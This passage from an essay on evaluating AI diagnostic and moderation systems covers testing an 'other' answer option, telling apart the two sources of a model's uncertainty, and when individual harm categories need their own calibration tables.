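A second addition is an "other" option for cases that the listed answers don't cover. Most models in the rheumatology test ignored this option, so the evaluator also has to include cases where "other" is correct, and report how often the system chooses it in those cases and how often it chooses it by mistake. Laya's results show why both figures are necessary. Laya found half of the missing diagnoses but also rejected most of the correct lists.

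It would also help to know why a system is unsure. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the same probability can describe two situations. The symptoms may fit several diseases, in which case the patient needs another test, or the case may be unlike anything the model has learned from, in which case a doctor should take over. The paper proposes estimating how uncertain the probabilities themselves are. A chatbot could ask the user a question in the first situation and refer the case to a human reviewer in the second. Methods for separating the two are less established than calibration scores, so this part of a report would be harder to standardize.

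Only answers that would change the operator's decision at a low probability need their own calibration table. A moderation system with 14 categories of harm may have two or three where a probability of 1% would change what the operator does. Those categories need enough labeled cases to test probabilities that low, and the rest need only an overall score.
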